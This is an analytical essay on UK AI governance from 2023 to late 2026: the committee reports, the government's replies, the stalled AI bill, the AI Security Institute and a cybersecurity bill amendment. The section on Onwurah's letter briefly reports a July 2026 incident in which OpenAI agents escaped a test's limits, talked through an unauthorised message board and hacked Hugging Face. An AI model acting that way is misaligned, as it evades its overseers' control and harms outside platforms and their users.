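In August 2023 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee argued that a bill in the next King's Speech would "help, not hinder" Sunak's ambition to lead on AI governance. In May 2024 it asked only that the next government be ready to legislate if the existing approach failed. It also did not repeat its request for the due-regard duty, although DSIT still expected to introduce one.

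The election only partly explains this. That Parliament had no time left for a bill, but the MPs could have asked the next government to include one in its first King's Speech. They did not explain why they had not done so.

One likely reason is that the race with the EU was over, because the European Parliament had approved the AI Act in March 2024. Ministers had also made some concessions by promising the gap analysis and setting conditions for legislation. Clark had adopted a similar test in February. In April the Financial Times had reported that officials were beginning to draft a law on large language models, so the MPs may have felt that the government was moving towards their position.

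The committee's divisions may also have mattered. The minutes of the meeting that agreed the report list only five members, all Conservatives, and record no votes against any paragraph. Metcalfe, who had opposed an early bill, chaired the meeting. But most of the text must have existed before that day, so the attendance probably matters less than the doubts Metcalfe had already expressed in December.

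The committee was also less cautious about particular laws than about a general AI bill. It wanted ministers and regulators to require independent testing of AI tools before organisations used them. Companies would have to publish statistics on bias in their tools' outputs, much as larger employers must by law report their pay gaps. On copyright, a working group had failed to agree a voluntary code. The committee expected a licensing system, payments for past infringements and probably a new authority to administer these arrangements, with the government enforcing a settlement if the two sides could not reach one. Accepting these proposals would almost certainly have required new legislation, even if the gap analysis had found nothing wrong with the regulators' powers.

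## The January 2025 reply and what became of its promises

Parliament dissolved for the election on 30 May 2024, two days after the committee published its final report. By convention ministers should have replied by late July, but by then Labour had won power under Keir Starmer and the committee no longer existed. In September MPs elected Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP and former Ofcom engineer, to chair the new committee, and the other members joined in October. The new committee published the government's reply on 10 January 2025 as its first special report.

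The election accounts for most of the seven-month delay. Counting two months from October, ministers were only about three weeks late.

### The promise of a law

Ministers promised to consult shortly on "highly targeted" legislation. It would place "binding requirements on the handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI systems, according to Wiggin's *Governance of AI*. Labour had made much the same commitment in its manifesto. The King's Speech of July 2024 had also mentioned such legislation, but the government listed no AI bill in its programme.

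Three days later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) scheduled the consultation for spring 2025, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon (Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*). The document was the official response to a plan for economic growth through AI by Matt Clifford, who had defended the previous government's caution before the committee in 2023.

For most other uses of AI, Labour kept the Conservatives' approach. Ministers wrote that existing regulators were "best placed to apply rules to the use of AI" in their own sectors. A new Regulatory Innovation Office would help them update their rules, approve products faster and work together. DSIT had proposed a similar division in February 2024, but had set conditions the government would have to meet before legislating on the most capable models, whereas Labour had apparently already decided to legislate.

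SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) and A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) both report that the government agreed with the committee that AI-specific legislation was required. Wiggin reports that ministers welcomed the committee's findings on the need to legislate. But in May 2024 the committee had asked only that the next government "stand ready" to legislate if the existing approach failed.

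The January 2025 reply fits the 2023 interim report better, since the committee was then demanding a bill. But the committee had wanted the bill to give regulators a due-regard duty, whereas Labour was promising a law that would bind companies. None of the four legal summaries mentions the duty.

The difference in wording would hardly have mattered if the government had introduced the bill. But the committee had also asked ministers to publish their criteria for legislating and to report against them every quarter. Those requests made most sense for a government that was still undecided. Once ministers said they would legislate, they had little reason to explain what would persuade them to, and when the bill stalled, Parliament had no published criteria to hold them to.

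### The other recommendations

The government responded to all 62 of the committee's recommendations, by Whittaker's count, though some responses did not address what the committee had asked. The table covers the main requests and two of the twelve challenges.

| What the committee asked for | What ministers answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness to introduce an AI law | A consultation on a law for the most powerful models | Accepted, and more |
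| Publication of the gap analysis | Continued work with regulators | Not answered |
| More money for regulators | Funding for AI expertise, with no reported sum | Partly accepted |
| A levy on industry to help pay for it | None reported | Apparently not answered |
| Criteria for legislating, with quarterly reports | None reported | Apparently not answered |
| Details of the institute's access to models | Many details were commercially sensitive | Mostly refused |
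| Use of the algorithm register by all public bodies | Compulsory for central departments and about 85 other bodies | Partly accepted |
| Action on misrepresentation | Ofcom was working on false and misleading AI content | Partly accepted |
| A copyright settlement, with licensing and payment | A separate consultation | Not settled |

The missing gap analysis weakened the rest of the government's case. Ministers were confident that existing regulators could handle most AI, but the analysis was supposed to establish whether they could. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights cast doubt on this in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It described the law as "patchy and confused", found that no single body coordinated the regulation of AI, and warned that people harmed by AI could be left without redress.

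They also criticised developers' freedom to pass legal liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have less money and are less able to spot the risks. A DSIT official had raised the same problem with the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in November 2023, and it was still unresolved almost three years later.

On access to models, ministers said only that the AI Safety Institute was working with several developers. Wiggin adds that the institute was still trying to secure agreements for testing before and after release, so some of the arrangements announced at Bletchley Park were evidently incomplete 14 months later. The committee had also asked the government to name any company that had refused access. Commercial sensitivity is a good reason to withhold test results for an unreleased product, but a weaker reason to withhold a company's name.

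The government and the committee disagreed more openly about copyright. In December 2024 ministers began a consultation, and their preferred option would let developers train models on copyrighted work unless its owners had opted out. The reply left the question to this consultation, which had started from a position much less favourable to authors than the committee's.

The algorithm register, which held only six reports in late 2023, shows the clearest progress. Officials began phasing in compulsory use by departments in March 2024, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Each organisation had to list the tools the rules covered, including those that significantly influenced decisions.

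In the reply, ministers promised to publish "shortly" a policy explaining who had to take part. That policy, the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), had already come out on 17 December, more than three weeks earlier, so presumably nobody had updated the draft reply.

Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* later counted 136 records from 73 public bodies. Some are voluntary, because the compulsory scheme does not cover councils. One of these describes a Camden Council tool that identifies tenants who are falling behind on rent. The total is a large improvement on six, but it does not show how many tools remain unlisted.

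### The bill that did not arrive

The government had not opened the consultation by the end of spring 2025. By summer Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was planning a broader bill for the next parliamentary session, covering copyright as well as safety. This would have met more of the committee's concerns than the "highly targeted" bill, but it tied safety legislation that might have passed fairly easily to the dispute over copyright, one of the most bitter in AI policy.

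Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. Under her, DSIT answered calls for binding rules by insisting that AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep pace with the technology, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Kendall was "especially worried" about teenagers' use of chatbots. The department's answer was hard to reconcile with the January reply, in which ministers wanted new requirements for the companies building the most powerful models.

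In a parliamentary debate in December 2025, a speaker who had worked for Ofcom objected that existing enforcement depends on being able to audit the people who provide a service. According to Westminster Brief's *AI safety*, the speaker warned that regulators had no equivalent mechanism for services provided by AI tools. If that is right, regulators would need new ways to enforce existing rules as well as more staff.

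The promised bill did not appear in the session that opened in 2026 either. In the Lords on 4 June, a peer complained that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but "have hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The peer thought Britain was afraid of impeding growth and saw Europe as a warning.

By September Andy Burnham was prime minister, and responsibility for AI had moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Kanishka Narayan, who had been a junior AI minister since September 2025, now attended Cabinet. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

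### An institute with a new name

In February 2025, before the AI Safety Institute had gained any legal status, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. This made the institute even less of an answer to bias, the first of the committee's challenges.

In January 2025, ministers promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, which would not necessarily have given it legal powers. They said the change was meant to strengthen the institute's role in "leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers". An Act could have made the institute harder to abolish and given it clearer duties while leaving companies free to refuse its requests.

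The institute has nevertheless become much more capable. Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it employed over a hundred technical experts. As of May 2024, it had published results only for models that were already public. In October 2026, it was evaluating the latest generation of models after working with developers and the US government.

In November 2026 the institute's access to models still depended on the companies' consent. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), voluntary cooperation could not guarantee that the institute would get access to a model before release, that a company would disclose an incident, or that any action would follow if the institute thought a model was dangerous and its developer disagreed.

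### Onwurah's letter

An incident in July 2026 made the weakness of voluntary arrangements clearer. Several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether ministers still thought companies' voluntary commitments were enough or were considering new legal requirements. She also asked what companies had to report after such an incident and how confident the government was in their safety tests. Her predecessor, Greg Clark, had asked ministers similar questions before the 2024 election.

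The letter also concerned Clifford. He had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what safeguards existed.

She asked whether voluntary commitments remain sufficient, which is close to the test the old committee had set in its final report, and she did not demand a particular bill. But the question was more pointed by 2026, because ministers had already said they would legislate. Politics Home's *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (2026) reports that the technology committee's chair called for urgent regulation in early December, after warnings that AI could threaten the encryption used on the internet.

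### Some powers through a cybersecurity bill

On 12 October the government said it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, already before Parliament, to address some AI risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers wanted to better protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, including against autonomous systems that evade human control. They would also examine how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses.

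A week later they tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would consult industry and write further rules in secondary legislation, which Parliament usually examines less closely than a bill.

In the critical commentary *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the amendment much more broadly. Smith argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused. On this reading, a model's developer could come within the law as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used the model. Smith also objects that ministers introduced such broad powers at the last substantive stage for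 amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps one day to examine them.

These accounts are compatible, because ministers can take a broad power and decide later how to use it. Even on Smith's reading, the bill would be an odd substitute for the one Labour had promised. It would cover a developer because an important British organisation relied on its model, however dangerous the model was. It is unclear how that would help with powerful models that no such organisation had yet adopted, which are the ones the institute most needs to test.

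The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had meanwhile begun its own inquiry. It took evidence on 13 October from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, and then questioned representatives of four leading developers. The MPs said in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that they would use this evidence to assess the protections in the cybersecurity bill.

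They published their first report on 18 November, a month after the government tabled its amendment, and still found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps, among them the lack of:

- legal powers to obtain access to models;
- independent checks on companies' safety claims;
- compulsory reporting of incidents;
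- powers to restrict or halt the use of a model.

The MPs wanted targeted legislation and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Seven of the committee's 11 members were Labour, including its chair, Liam Byrne, so the call to legislate came from a committee with a governing-party majority, as it had in 2023.

### Why ministers now resist a law

In his October speech, Narayan said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary" but would not rely on law alone. He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the state created inspectors in 1833. The example supports his argument for expert institutions, but it is also a good argument for the promised bill, because the factory inspectors had laws to enforce and the AI Security Institute's experts have no comparable law.

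Narayan also argued that no country could isolate itself from openly released models, and said that AI would be a central subject of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further on 6 December, telling the BBC that no country could pass a law to slow or regulate frontier AI on its own, and that such a law might leave Britain without access to the best models. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. That same week the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for such testing to become the norm.

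The value of access to the leading developers' models is a better explanation for the change of policy than the developers' location. Location cannot explain it, because most of these developers were already foreign in January 2025, when ministers promised binding rules for them. The institute had found that two OpenAI tools could defeat its hardest hacking test in five hours, and a country without such tools might struggle to defend itself against people who had them. Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American models if the government created a new regulator.

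It is much less clear how likely companies are to withhold their models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK, compared with the United States. The figure for the EU, which has the AI Act, was 11%. If Britain is a fair guide to what would have happened in the EU without the Act, the Act accounts for only about four percentage points of that 11%. This estimate is rough, and companies might give up the British market more readily than the much larger European one. But it suggests that a British law would be more likely to lead companies to withhold some models from Britain than all of them.

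Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. By convention, the government has until mid-January 2027 to respond to his committee's report.
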